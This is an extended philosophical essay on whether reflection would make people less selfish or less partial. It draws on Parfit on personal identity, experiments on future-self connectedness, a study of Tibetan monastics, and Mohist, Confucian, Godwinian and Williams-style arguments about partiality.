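De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution could give people the ability to discover truths that reduce their reproductive success, because that ability comes with the general ability to reason. The ability to reason about food and predators also lets people do advanced physics, which was no use to their ancestors, and it may let them see moral truths as well. The two philosophers add that leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism reached similar conclusions about benevolence.

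Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, objects that the package explanation is complete without moral truth. If belief in benevolence is a by-product of a generally useful ability to reason, that explains why people hold it, whether or not it is true. A belief can be false even if it doesn't help its holder reproduce.

Roger Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that the religious traditions agree as much as de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest. Most of them base duties on roles and on returning favours, which is very different from weighing everyone's good equally. An egoist could also point out that these traditions widely accept some self-love.

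Crisp also argues that egoism is at least as safe from evolutionary debunking as impartial benevolence, since evolution tends to favour a moderate bias toward oneself and one's relatives, not pure egoism. Kahane (2014) similarly argues in *Evolution and Impartiality* that a strict egoist would probably have done badly in the small, close-knit groups in which our ancestors lived, so evolution may explain why most people reject egoism. If a belief is safer because it did not help our ancestors reproduce, then egoism is safer too. But this reply does not help ordinary people like Anna, who puts her son and herself ahead of strangers but still thinks strangers matter, because evolution explains her view better than it explains egoism or impartial benevolence.

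Kahane's main objection does defend Anna. Under the principle of impartial benevolence, people should weigh everyone's good equally, but the principle doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To apply it, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need beliefs such as that suffering is bad. Yet that belief has one of the most obvious evolutionary explanations, since an animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a belief, we have to stop believing that suffering is bad, and we can no longer get practical advice from impartial benevolence. If we can keep that belief despite its origin, perhaps because it still seems true after careful thought, then Anna can defend her partiality in the same way.

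De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this problem. They replied that if evolution discredited every theory of well-being equally, none would have an advantage over the others, and this would not prove them all false. Kahane answers with the example of a cult whose members discover that they admire their leader only because someone brainwashed them. They should not then go back to arguing about why the leader is so great.

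They could also accept the evolutionary explanation for partiality but reject it for the belief that pain is bad. Kahane thinks this is hopeless, because a tendency to look after yourself is useless unless you also have some idea of what is good or bad for you, so evolution must have produced both together. It would be better to show that the belief that pain is bad survives careful thought and that favouring oneself does not. But if they could show that, they would not need to appeal to evolution.

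I find Kahane's dilemma

 hard to escape, and it leaves the evolutionary argument unable to single out self-concern. Crisp nevertheless reports a change of mind. He had defended something like Sidgwick's dualism in 2006, but by 2025 he had begun to doubt that self-interest is rational, partly because of doubts about personal identity and partly because of a thought experiment about two planets. On one planet, rational beings sacrifice value for no reason at all. On the other, they are completely unselfish and give no weight to the fact that a benefit would be their own. Crisp finds the first group's rationality more doubtful than the second's.

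Many people will share that reaction, but it shows only that unselfish beings need not be mistaken. To show that selfish beings are mistaken, Crisp would need to describe a third planet, whose inhabitants favour themselves and seem irrational to us for doing so. Crisp does not press the conclusion, because he thinks that equally capable philosophers who disagree should all suspend judgement. He also says that agreement between the main moral theories looks as distant as it did a century ago.

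### Brandt's test for desires

Debunking arguments threaten beliefs about what people ought to do. A person might have no such beliefs and simply want to be happy. As Hauskeller points out, someone who wants to survive can rationally keep looking after himself even if he doubts that any objective moral truth requires him to.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a way to criticise desires directly, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter, without anyone offering praise, blame or rewards. Brandt counted a desire as irrational if it would not survive this process. Suppose a man hoards tinned food because his family went hungry when he was a boy. Each time he feels the urge to buy more, he pictures his full cupboards and the supermarket down the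 road. His desire is irrational by Brandt's test if it eventually fades, but not if it persists however many times he does this.

Brandt concluded that ordinary benevolence would generally pass this test. Children learn early to feel distress at other people's distress, and knowing more about suffering does not show that this reaction was misplaced. Egoists therefore cannot dismiss concern for others as a leftover from childhood that clear thinking would remove. Self-interest should also pass. Comfort is pleasant and pain hurts, so thinking vividly about them should not make Bob stop wanting comfort and avoiding pain. Brandt did not assume that all fully informed people would be benevolent, and when he asked which moral code rational people would support, he considered selfish people as well as benevolent ones.

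The test could still change the balance between selfish and impartial desires. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* asked whether people really have selfish values or just act on an unspoken, false assumption that other people's experiences are less real than their own. If Bob neglects Sally because her pain seems faint to him, picturing it vividly might change him a great deal, but more exposure may do nothing if he already understands her pain and doesn't care.

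David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can come to mind in different forms, such as words or pictures, and that the form may affect which desires survive Brandt's test. A film about one starving child and a table of child deaths might leave the same viewer with different desires. Bob could also spend the time vividly imagining his own old age and become more careful with his money. The test offers no obvious way to decide which result is right.

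### The egoist who makes no error

Suppose Bob passes Brandt's test. He knows all the relevant facts, his desires fit together, and he is content to go on caring only about himself. Many anti-realists, who believe that nothing is valuable independently of what people value, would say that he has made no mistake:

1. A person's basic values can be mistaken only by standards that follow from the person's own values, together with the facts.
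2. Bob's values are consistent with one another and with the facts.
3. Therefore Bob makes no error in being an egoist.

Street holds such a view, called constructivism. As Dale and Saad describe it, moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. If evolution had given people different attitudes, the moral facts would have been different too. Street has defended the view even for an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture people and whose values are perfectly coherent. He is dangerous, and everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him, but on Street's view he has not overlooked any truth about what he should value.

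Realists reply that some desires are mistaken however well they fit together. Parfit imagined a man who cares in the usual way about his pleasures and pains, except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although he knows that Tuesday's agony will feel just as bad when it comes. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Street answered that once we imagine such a man in enough detail, he seems very strange but not irrational. Even if Parfit is right about Tuesdays, Bob's case is harder for realists, because many people think that whose pain it is, unlike the day of the week, makes a difference. Parfit himself thought that people often have sufficient reason to put their own good first.

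The anti-realist argument also applies to very few people, because few are like Bob. Someone who already thinks that suffering is bad, whoever feels it, can criticise herself by her own standards when she ignores a stranger she could easily help. Reflection could make her less selfish without showing her any moral truth beyond her own values. But her love for her son is also one of her values, and consistency alone does not determine which value should take priority. Kahane thinks that strict impartiality is very hard to defend if moral truth comes from people's attitudes, since those attitudes include the partial feelings that make people resist impartiality. If the anti-realists are right, two people who initially weigh their concerns differently could both reflect perfectly and still disagree.

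### Would an agent that could rewrite itself stay selfish?

An egoist might still have a reason, by his own standards, to change his values if he would do better with different ones. Wei Dai raised this possibility in 2011 using a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 had it landed tails. You know all this, and the coin lands tails.

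Before the toss, someone who would pay can expect to gain ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, while someone who would refuse can expect nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying only costs them $100. So before the toss, a selfish person might want to be someone who pays, but after it lands tails they might want to refuse. That person would rewrite their own mind before the toss, if they could, to make sure they paid.

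Dai considered three ways to build a selfish agent:

- **An agent that values its own perceptions.** It cares only about what it will experience. Once it sees tails, it can no longer experience the $10,000, so it refuses to pay.
- **An agent with a fixed description of itself.** Its designer gives it a detailed description of one individual, and it values that individual's welfare however the coin lands. It pays, because the same individual would have gained $10,000 if the coin had landed heads.
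- **An agent whose concern narrows.** This is the agent from the first section, whose concern shrinks with each observation. When it sees tails, it stops caring about the version of itself that would have seen heads, so it refuses to pay.

Dai argued that people cannot have started out with a fixed description of themselves, because nobody is born with a detailed one in their brain. So if humans are selfish, they probably are, or once were, like one of the two agents that refuse. Both of those agents would want to rewrite themselves before the toss. Dai's argument suggests that human selfishness, at least in its original form, would not survive in someone who could rewrite their own mind.

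One commenter objected that there may be no right answer to counterfactual mugging. Dai replied with a simpler case. An egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist expects to become both copies, so it prefers the two units. But the copy that chooses will care only about its own pleasure and take the one unit, so the egoist would want to rewrite itself before it is copied.

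In both cases, though, the rewritten egoist would care about its copies and about how it would have fared if a coin had landed differently, but the change would do nothing for strangers such as Sally. An agent whose concern had narrowed would become impartial only by undoing the narrowing, which is the other course Dai considered.

Another reply on the same page was that caring about one particular individual is already a consistent aim, provided it includes how that individual would have fared in other circumstances. Dai answered that this does not explain how people come to care about *themselves*, since they are born without a description of who they are. The response was that a brain needs only a way of pointing to its owner, much as a computer stores the location of a file. The same location would lead to different data on another computer, but it still leads to the same file if the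 whole computer is moved to another room. Similarly, "look after this person" would refer to Bob in Bob's brain and to Sally in Sally's. Bob could then rewrite himself to care about Bob's welfare however any coin might land, and he would never have a reason to change again. He would hand over the $100 while remaining just as selfish as before.

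## Does doubting that there is a lasting self weaken self-concern?

Bob's rewritten brain would look after one person, Bob, for as long as he lived. That aim seems clear because most people assume that a single self lasts from birth to death. Buddhist philosophers have long denied this, as did Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit found that he cared less about himself and more about others once he gave up the assumption, and many Buddhists expect the same of anyone who does. Psychologists can test this by altering how much people expect to change over time, and by studying monks and nuns who have spent years learning arguments that there is no self.

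### The teletransporter

Parfit imagined travelling to Mars by teletransporter. A scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy wakes up with his memories, his plans, and even the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people would say that Parfit has travelled to Mars, and others that he has died and somebody exactly like him now exists.

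Several years later he tries a newer scanner, which doesn't destroy his body but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He talks by video to his copy on Mars, who promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. Parfit argued that the dying man should regard his situation as about as good as ordinary survival, even though it looks as if someone else is taking over his life, because the copy has everything that matters in survival.

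His reason was a view he called reductionism, which holds that a person's survival consists only in physical and psychological links, such as the continued existence of a brain, memories of past experiences, and intentions that the person later carries out. Someone who knew all of these links would have no further fact to learn about whether the man on Mars was *really* Parfit. Parfit compared people to nations. France exists, but its existence involves nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory.

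Parfit called the direct psychological links connectedness. It comes in degrees: a woman of seventy has thousands of links to herself yesterday, but very few to the ten-year-old she once was. She is still the same person on the psychological version of his view, because each day of her life was strongly connected to the next. He called this overlapping chain continuity. He thought that both relations matter, and this led to an argument that people may care less about their distant futures:

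1. Since there is no further fact, connectedness and continuity are what give a person reason for special concern about their own future.
2. Connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods.
3. It can be rational to care less when one of the grounds for caring is weaker.
4. Therefore a person can rationally care less about their distant future than about tomorrow.

If Bob faces a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years, he may care less about the later one, even if he is certain it will come.

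Some philosophers go further and hold that if reductionism is true, nobody has any special reason to care about their own future. Bob would then have no more reason to prevent his own pain next year than to prevent Sally's. Parfit called this the Extreme Claim. He thought a reductionist could reasonably accept either this or the Moderate Claim, which says that psychological links do justify special concern, and he knew of no argument that refuted either. Only the Extreme Claim implies that self-concern is a mistake that reflection should remove entirely.

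Before Parfit became a reductionist, his life seemed to him like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. Afterwards, the walls disappeared, other people felt closer, and his own death seemed less bad. But he still cared much more about his own future than about a stranger's. He expected the same of anyone else who came to accept this view, since evolution would have selected for such concern whether or not it was justified. He believed that hard thinking could briefly "stun" this concern, but that it would soon revive. He compared his remaining doubts to the fear he felt when looking down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, even though he knew he was safe.

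### Concern without a deep fact

One reply uses the Extreme Claim to argue against reductionism. Pomona College's *Practical consequences of reductionism* (1999), a set of lecture notes, presents the argument that reductionism must be false because, if it were true, we would have no self-interested reason to care about our futures, and we obviously do. This will not persuade anyone who already finds Parfit's arguments convincing, but it shows that people can feel surer of their self-concern than of any theory of what a self is.

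A reductionist can also keep special concern for her own future without believing in a lasting self. Anna's love for her son doesn't depend on his being the same person as her. If she can have good reason to care specially about him anyway, perhaps she can have good reason to care specially about the woman who will have her memories and carry out her plans. Parfit thought this argument failed because it assumes that Anna has reason to care about what happens to her son years from now, which a supporter of the Extreme Claim can question too. The two kinds of concern also feel different. Anna may dread her son's pain more than her own, but she doesn't expect to feel it, and perhaps only a deep fact about identity could justify expecting to feel a future pain.

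However, the failure of this argument does not establish the Extreme Claim, and people who care about themselves may not need an argument for doing so. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Robert Adams (1989) disagreed strongly with the practical conclusions that Parfit drew from reductionism. Discussing Parfit's argument from times to persons, Adams pointed out that Parfit treats pain as rationally important, and perhaps the smell of eucalyptus as unimportant, without arguing for the difference. Bob could likewise say that he cares about whoever will be psychologically linked to him and sees no need to base this concern on anything else.

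Even if Bob's concern for his future does weaken, strangers may not benefit. Parfit's example is a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may suffer for it in fifty years. The boy treats his older self rather like somebody else, so he feels free to enjoy himself now. Parfit concluded that we should call great imprudence immoral, because it is just as wrong to harm our later selves as to harm other people in the same way. But this argument can persuade the boy only if he already has some concern for other people.

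### Impatience and generosity

In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) tested whether people who feel less connected to their future selves are less willing to wait for rewards. A week or two before graduation, 141 students read either that graduation radically changes a person's core identity or that identity stays stable. They then chose between a $120 gift card in a week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one of them would win a card they had chosen. Those who had read that identity changes wanted an extra $67 on average to wait the year, compared with $51 for the others.

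A second experiment tested whether people were impatient only because they didn't know what they would want in a year. Letting them wait to choose the shop until the card became usable made them more patient, but feeling disconnected reduced their patience just as much as before. In a third experiment, Bartels and Urminsky changed people's sense of stability without giving them different facts. They asked students how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay the same. Thinking of ten seems hard, which can make people doubt that they are stable. The students asked about two reasons said they would wait 1.8 months longer for the price of a laptop to fall than those asked about ten.

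In the first four studies, these manipulations explained about 4% to 10% of the variation in patience. In the fifth, 57 students' sense of connectedness predicted their patience three weeks later, with a correlation of 0.29. The samples were small, and Bartels and Urminsky note that Shane Frederick found no such correlation in 2002.

In *Selfless giving*, Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) gave participants a 25% chance of winning $6 and asked them to decide in advance how much of it to give to the charity Save the Children. Some would receive the money in a week and others in a year. In the first study, with 125 people, those who felt less connected to the person they would be in a year gave more when the payment was a year away (the correlation between connectedness and giving was −0.26), but not when it was a week away (0.04).

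The next two studies manipulated connectedness, using methods like those in the studies of patience. When the money was due in a year, people who expected to change gave more. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations in the second study, which had 155 participants, and 0.6 in the third, which had 140. These effects are fairly large, but the decisions were about a few dollars that most participants would never receive. When the money was due in a week, expecting to change made no significant difference.

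That last result suggests that the participants cared less about the person who would otherwise receive the money, not more about children in need, because greater concern for the children should have increased giving at either date. The third study supports this interpretation. Students who expected to change were also more impatient, choosing the later payment in 18.0 of 32 decisions on average, compared with 21.6 for the others. Among those whose prize was a year away, the more impatient students gave more to charity.

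Feeling less connected to their future selves made people more impatient in some choices and more generous in others. In the charity task, the money would go either to Save the Children or to the participant's future self, so participants couldn't spend it today. The studies of patience didn't offer the option of giving money away. Neither design shows what a person who feels cut off from their future would do if they could give the money away, save it or spend it now. The smoking boy example suggests they might spend it on themselves now. Bartels and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson in which people who felt *more* connected to their future selves behaved less unethically toward others.

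The money can also go to someone the giver knows. In the fourth study, 68 people imagined splitting $155 between their future self and one of ten people close to them, not counting partners and children. They gave more when they felt more similar to that person than to their future self. Averaged over participants, this difference in similarity had a correlation of 0.71 with the amounts given in the 21 decisions, though the link was much weaker within any one person's answers. Someone who gives for this reason has become less selfish but not more impartial, since they favour whoever resembles them most.

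### Monks and nuns who deny the self

An experiment that lasts a few minutes can show only a limited amount about reflection, but the Tibetan Buddhist tradition has a much longer programme of it. The Indian philosopher Śāntideva taught that people who understand that there is no lasting self will fear death less, and so become less selfish and more caring. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction by comparing Tibetan monks and nuns from two monastic settlements in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans.

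Participants rated how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, and said whether they had a core self that never changes. They also ticked the thoughts that helped them face death. One option was that no self stays the same anyway. A questionnaire then measured several kinds of fear of death, including fear of "the loss and destruction of the self".

In the final task, participants imagined that they had six months to live. A single dose of medicine would give them another six months, but if they declined it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. They said whether they would keep the dose if it would give the stranger a month or less, two months, and so on up to more than five years.

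| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Take comfort in there being no lasting self | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would keep the medicine in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | no data |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | no data |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
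| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |

The monastics had clearly learned the doctrine, since every one of them rated their similarity to themselves in five years as zero. Yet they feared the annihilation of the self far more than any other group did, and most would not give up six months of life even if a stranger gained more than five years. Nichols and colleagues had predicted the opposite. When they asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should, the scholars' score for this fear was only 2.23. The monastics' total scores for fear of death matched those of most other groups, so the difference was specific to losing the self.

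### Why did the doctrine not help?

The monastics may have been more honest about what they would do. Nichols and colleagues could not rule this out, but they saw no good reason to think that Hindus, Christians and nonreligious Americans were all less honest than the monastics. The monastics may also have believed that their own lives would do more good than a random stranger's. Keeping the medicine could then have been an impartial decision, but that belief would not explain their fear.

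Nichols and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the monastics still felt they were lasting selves. People who remember a first kiss or picture next summer feel that they themselves had the one experience and will have the other, whatever they believe about identity. This feeling appears even in Tibetan autobiographies. The most famous one tells how the saint Milarepa came home, found his mother's bones in a heap of rags, and was overcome with grief, and its narrator seems to treat the loss as his own.

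Buddhist philosophers have their own version of this explanation. *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, Nichols and colleagues, 2015), which reported early results from the same project, draws on the Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa. He distinguished two kinds of attachment to the self. Philosophical self-grasping is a belief in the self that people acquire from bad philosophy, and good philosophy can remove it. Innate self-grasping is much deeper, and only years of meditation can remove it. None of the participants in the 2018 study were long-term meditators. If Tsongkhapa was right, their studies had changed their beliefs about the self but not their innate self-grasping.

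This would explain why the monastics were no less afraid than other people, but not why they were much more afraid. Garfield and colleagues suggest that Hindus and Christians expect to survive death as themselves, while the monastics no longer believe that any self passes from one life to the next. But the monastics still feel like selves in this life, so death threatens the only self they feel they have. They conclude that "a little Buddhism may be worse than none at all" for someone who wants to be less selfish. This account has trouble explaining the nonreligious Americans, many of whom presumably expect death to be the end, yet who were much less afraid than the monastics and much readier to give up the medicine. The monastics also reported believing in life after death about as strongly as the other religious groups did.

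The study cannot show that learning the doctrine caused the fear, because people already troubled by death may be more likely to enter a monastery. The researchers did not give the medicine task to lay Tibetans or Bhutanese, so the monastics' answers might reflect Tibetan exile communities or monastic life rather than the doctrine of no self. All the choices were hypothetical, and the monastics came from only one of several Buddhist traditions. But the results do count strongly against the idea that people who sincerely deny that there is a lasting self will automatically become less selfish.

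The monastics' answers also raise a doubt about the experiments on connectedness, which asked people how much their traits would change. In a later review, Urminsky and Bartels note that shared features are not always the best predictor of whether people judge someone to be the same person over time. A student who expects to have new tastes and ambitions in a year may still feel that the coming year will happen to *her*. The monastics gave the lowest possible rating for their similarity to themselves in five years, yet most refused to trade six months of their own lives for five years of someone else's.

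Nichols and colleagues wanted future research to test whether highly experienced meditators fear annihilation less. If they do, and are also less selfish, Tsongkhapa would say that meditation removes a deep error that argument cannot remove. Bob could reply that he has already accepted every argument against the self, and that years of practice designed to change his feelings would replace his values rather than correct them.

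## Would reflection remove special concern for family, friends and community?

If meditation freed Anna from all concern about her own future, she might still love her son as much as before. Partiality toward other people therefore needs to be considered separately from selfishness. Many philosophers who think egoism is plainly wrong believe that Anna is right to put her son first, while others have argued for more than two thousand years that it should make no difference that he is her son.

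### Mozi and Mencius

Mozi, a Chinese thinker of the fifth century BCE, taught *jian ai*, or inclusive care, which meant that people should care as much about others' lives, families and communities as about their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* sets out the main argument that he and his followers, the Mohists, gave. If people cared about other states as they care about their own, nobody would send an army against a neighbouring state. If they cared about other clans in the same way, feuds would stop. The Mohists blamed wars and feuds on excluding outsiders, and concluded that inclusive care would benefit everyone.

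But the Mohists compared inclusive care only with "exclusion", by which they meant despising and hurting outsiders. They never seriously considered someone who loves her family most but also wishes strangers well, and so wouldn't start wars. Their argument shows that we should care about everyone, but not that we should do so equally.

Another Mohist argument starts from a man's partiality to his own family. The podcast episode *Mohism Two Arguments for Impartial Caring*, from This Is the Way, discusses a passage in which a soldier leaving for battle must entrust his parents, wife and children to somebody. The Mohists expected him to choose a person who practised inclusive care, even if he rejected the doctrine himself. They thought this made him inconsistent, because they assumed that anyone who prefers others to live a certain way is committed to it as a rule for everyone. But the soldier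 makes this choice because he loves his own family. Even a thoroughly partial man could want other people to be impartial enough to look after his family. The soldier might do better still with a friend who was especially fond of his children.

In practice the Mohists asked for much less than equal treatment. Their examples of inclusive care are mostly about not harming others, helping neighbours, and supporting orphans and old people without family. They also counted kind fathers and devoted sons among the things that make a society good, and a father can't be kind in that sense without favouring his own children. According to *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*, Loy Hui-chieh's article *On the Argument for Jian'ai* holds that inclusive care never implied equal obligations to everyone. Yet other Mohist passages tell people to regard others' families as they regard their own. A Mohist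 called Yi Zhi tried to combine the two ideas: "In care, no degrees; in practice, begin from what is close."

The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who lived about a century after Mozi, was scathing about impartial caring. In a passage that This Is the Way's *Mencius Against Mohist Impartialism* quotes, he equated it with having no father, and living without a father or a ruler with being an animal. He was more careful in his exchange with Yi Zhi, a Mohist who had given his own parents a lavish funeral although Mohists condemned expensive funerals as a waste. In the *Mencius*, Yi Zhi explains that love has no degrees but that people should begin by showing it to their parents. Mencius asks whether he really believes that a man feels no more affection for his brother's child than for a neighbour's.

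Mencius added that Yi Zhi had given morality two roots when it should have one. Many readers take the single root to be natural love of family, which grows outward to other people and weakens with distance. *Normative Theory in the Mencius* rejects the idea that Mencius appealed to natural love to rule out inclusive care. It reads him as accusing the Mohists of holding a universal attitude and a partial one at the same time.

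Yi Zhi's case resembles that of the Tibetan monastics who answered questions about death. He sincerely believed in equal love, but his feelings for his parents had apparently not changed. This is some evidence that a doctrine alone will not make partial feelings disappear. It doesn't show that the feelings are justified, and Yi Zhi might have come to regret spending so much on his parents' funeral. Mencius thought that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, whoever the child's parents were. He and Yi Zhi agreed that strangers matter and that a man should look after his parents first, but they disagreed about whether he should also love his parents more.

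### Godwin's fire

William Godwin, the English founder of philosophical anarchism, posed a choice that Yi Zhi had been able to avoid. In his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), a palace is on fire and you can save either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid, who happens to be your mother. Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin believed had cured thousands of readers of error and vice. Godwin argued that you should save Fénelon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) notes that he changed the mother to a father in later editions, but he never withdrew the case. In the revised chapter, *Of Justice*, the servant is a valet, and Godwin adds that if he had been the valet, he ought to have chosen to die.

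Godwin asked what magic there is in the pronoun "my" that could justify overturning impartial truth. He argued that two people cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors, because one benefactor cannot be both better and worse than the other. He assumed that to prefer someone is to judge that they are worth more. But two neighbours can agree on every fact about their sons, including which boy is kinder, and each can still put their own son first without judging him worth more. Their aims are agent-relative, since each aims at the good of their own son, and Godwin took for granted that only agent-neutral aims are legitimate.

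Even in that chapter, Godwin allowed people to provide for their relatives before strangers in ordinary cases because, he argued, society looked after the needy so haphazardly that everyone needed somebody with a particular duty to help them. But he thought this argument weak and said that more urgent needs would constantly override it. He also regarded property as a trust and thought an owner had no right to spend a shilling of it on a whim. By that standard, Anna could hardly have kept fifty million dollars for one boy.

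Godwin later changed his mind about part of this. He married the writer Mary Wollstonecraft in 1797, and she died that September after giving birth, leaving him to raise the baby and her older daughter. In 1800 he listed three main errors in his book. Two were condemning private affections without qualification and overlooking that feeling, not judgement, is the source of human action. He said that reading David Hume had corrected both errors, and some critics also see Wollstonecraft's influence. Godwin had been a famous opponent of family favouritism, but several years of further thought led him to make more room for it. This is only one case, but it counts against the assumption that reflection always pushes people toward impartiality.

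The following year, in *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*, Godwin explained what he had given up and what he had kept. He distinguished the motive of an action from what makes the action virtuous. A father should look after his child out of love, without constantly thinking about the general good, but his care is virtuous because it adds to the happiness of everyone taken together.

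This changed how Godwin thought about the fire. He wrote that hardly anyone would blame a man who rushed to save his father, because the same feeling would lead the man to do a thousand good things. Godwin now weighed the good that Fénelon would do against the good that comes from a lifelong habit of filial love, and whom to save depended on how unequal the two lives were. He no longer wanted people to act without partiality, but he still thought they should restrain it. He disapproved of a parent who would let millions die to spare a child a moment's displeasure, and he thought that Lucius Junius Brutus probably did well to execute his own sons to save the Roman republic.

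### Singer's expanding circle

Godwin never explained why someone who loves her family should accept an impartial criterion in the first place. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, argued that the practice of giving reasons leads people to it:

1. Suppose a woman takes nuts that others have gathered but objects when they take hers. They will ask her why the two cases differ, and "because it benefits me" will not satisfy them.
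2. She has to offer a reason that the whole group could accept, for instance that good fighters deserve more. That reason would also entitle anyone else who fights as well as she does.
3. From this shared point of view, her own interests and those of her relatives matter no more than other people's.
4. If "it benefits me" is not a good enough reason within her society, "it benefits my society" is not a good enough reason between societies.
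5. People who reason consistently will therefore come to give equal weight to the interests of all humans, and eventually of every creature that can feel pleasure or pain.

Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't tell where it will take them. The first people who counted by cutting notches in sticks had no idea that this would lead to square roots. One of Singer's historical examples is a French law under which the state confiscated a foreigner's property when he died. The revolutionary assembly abolished it in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Napoleon's legal code then limited the reform to citizens of countries that treated the French equally well, and France dropped that restriction in 1819. The example fits Singer's theory, but a government that wanted foreign investment would have had reason to make the same changes.

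The fourth step supports less than Singer needed. His example of an inconsistent person says that her act is right and a foreigner's is wrong merely because hers benefits her society. Some people have reasoned this way. The Bible forbids the Israelites to treat one another as slaves but allows them to buy slaves from the surrounding nations. But a patriot who thinks that everyone may favour their own country is consistent, and so is Anna, who expects other parents to favour their own children. Singer accepted this kind of partiality within a society. He wrote that ethical systems everywhere recognise special duties to kin, but "within a framework of impartiality", so that my duties to my family are no more important than yours to your family. People can treat nations in the same way without being inconsistent.

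Singer relied on a different argument to get from consistency to equal concern, one he used against rival moral principles in general. Suppose Anna defends the principle that parents should put their own children first. If she says everyone benefits when parents do this, then her basic principle is really the equal consideration of everyone's interests. If she is only expressing a preference, it should count for no more than anyone else's. If she says the principle is simply true, whatever its effects on anyone, she must explain what such a truth could be and how she knows it. Singer thought nobody had given a plausible explanation.

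But Anna can put the same question to Singer about the equal consideration of interests. He answered that this principle relies only on the fact that people have interests and are rational enough to take a broader point of view. Anna can take that point of view, seeing her son as one child among two billion, and still wonder why she should act on it. Singer later came to think that reason can discover objective moral truths. This gives equal consideration a firmer basis, but it also makes it easier for Anna to say that parents' special duties are among those truths.

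In that chapter, Singer also limited his conclusion to what morality a group of reasoning people should adopt together. He treated what it is rational for an individual to do as a separate question. Anna could help choose impartial laws and vote for more foreign aid while still loving her son more than any other child.

### Williams, Wolf and Scheffler

Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to look for an impartial justification of love. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he discussed a man who can save either his wife or another person in danger, but not both. A moral philosopher might defend the man by saying that in situations like this it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams replied that a man who reasoned this way would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife.

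Many philosophers accept this about the moment of rescue but think that the man should still be able to justify himself afterwards. Susan Wolf disagreed in a 2012 essay named after Williams's phrase, arguing that even in calm reflection, a loving husband need not make his willingness to save his wife depend on whether doing so is morally permissible. If Wolf is right, Anna could reflect for years, find no impartial justification for saving her son first, and not feel that anything was missing. Love would still be open to criticism. If the husband saved his wife by throwing five other people off a raft, we would want more justification than the fact that she is his wife.

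Williams's deeper argument was about what he called ground projects, the commitments that give a person a reason to go on living at all. If raising her son is what makes Anna want a future, a moral duty to give him up would require her to abandon the source of her interest in anything, including morality. Williams thought no one could reasonably demand this of her.

This defence covers only the partial concerns that give someone a reason to go on living. Anna doesn't live in order to buy her son a third house, and most people don't live in order to favour their compatriots. A ground project need not involve love for anyone. Williams wrote elsewhere about the painter Gauguin, whom he imagined abandoning his family to paint in Tahiti. Another person's project might be to eradicate malaria. Williams's argument defends whatever someone cares about most deeply, whether selfish, partial or impartial,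 so it gives us no reason to expect different people's values to converge.

In *Moral Saints* (1982), Susan Wolf describes a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends every spare hour feeding the hungry has no time to read novels, play the oboe or improve his tennis. Wolf found this life unattractive and was glad that the people she loved did not lead it. She denied that it is always better to be morally better, but she did not conclude that morality must demand less. On this view, someone could accept a fully impartial morality and, without being confused, decide not to live up to it.

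One weakness of Wolf's argument is that the people judging the saint are potential friends, who would like him to be good company. A hungry stranger might judge him differently. The kidney donors described earlier also seem to combine unusual impartiality with good relationships, though they are far less single-minded than Wolf's saints.

Samuel Scheffler offered a more direct reason to think that partiality would survive reflection. In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), he argued that valuing a relationship partly means seeing it as giving you reasons. Suppose a man tells his oldest friend, "I treasure our friendship, but your being in hospital gives me no more reason to visit than any other patient's being there." The friend would conclude that the man doesn't treasure the friendship. If reflection showed Anna that her relationship to her son gave her no special reasons, it would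 also show her that she should not value the relationship for its own sake. Scheffler thought people have good reason to value many of their relationships, and so good reason to be partial.

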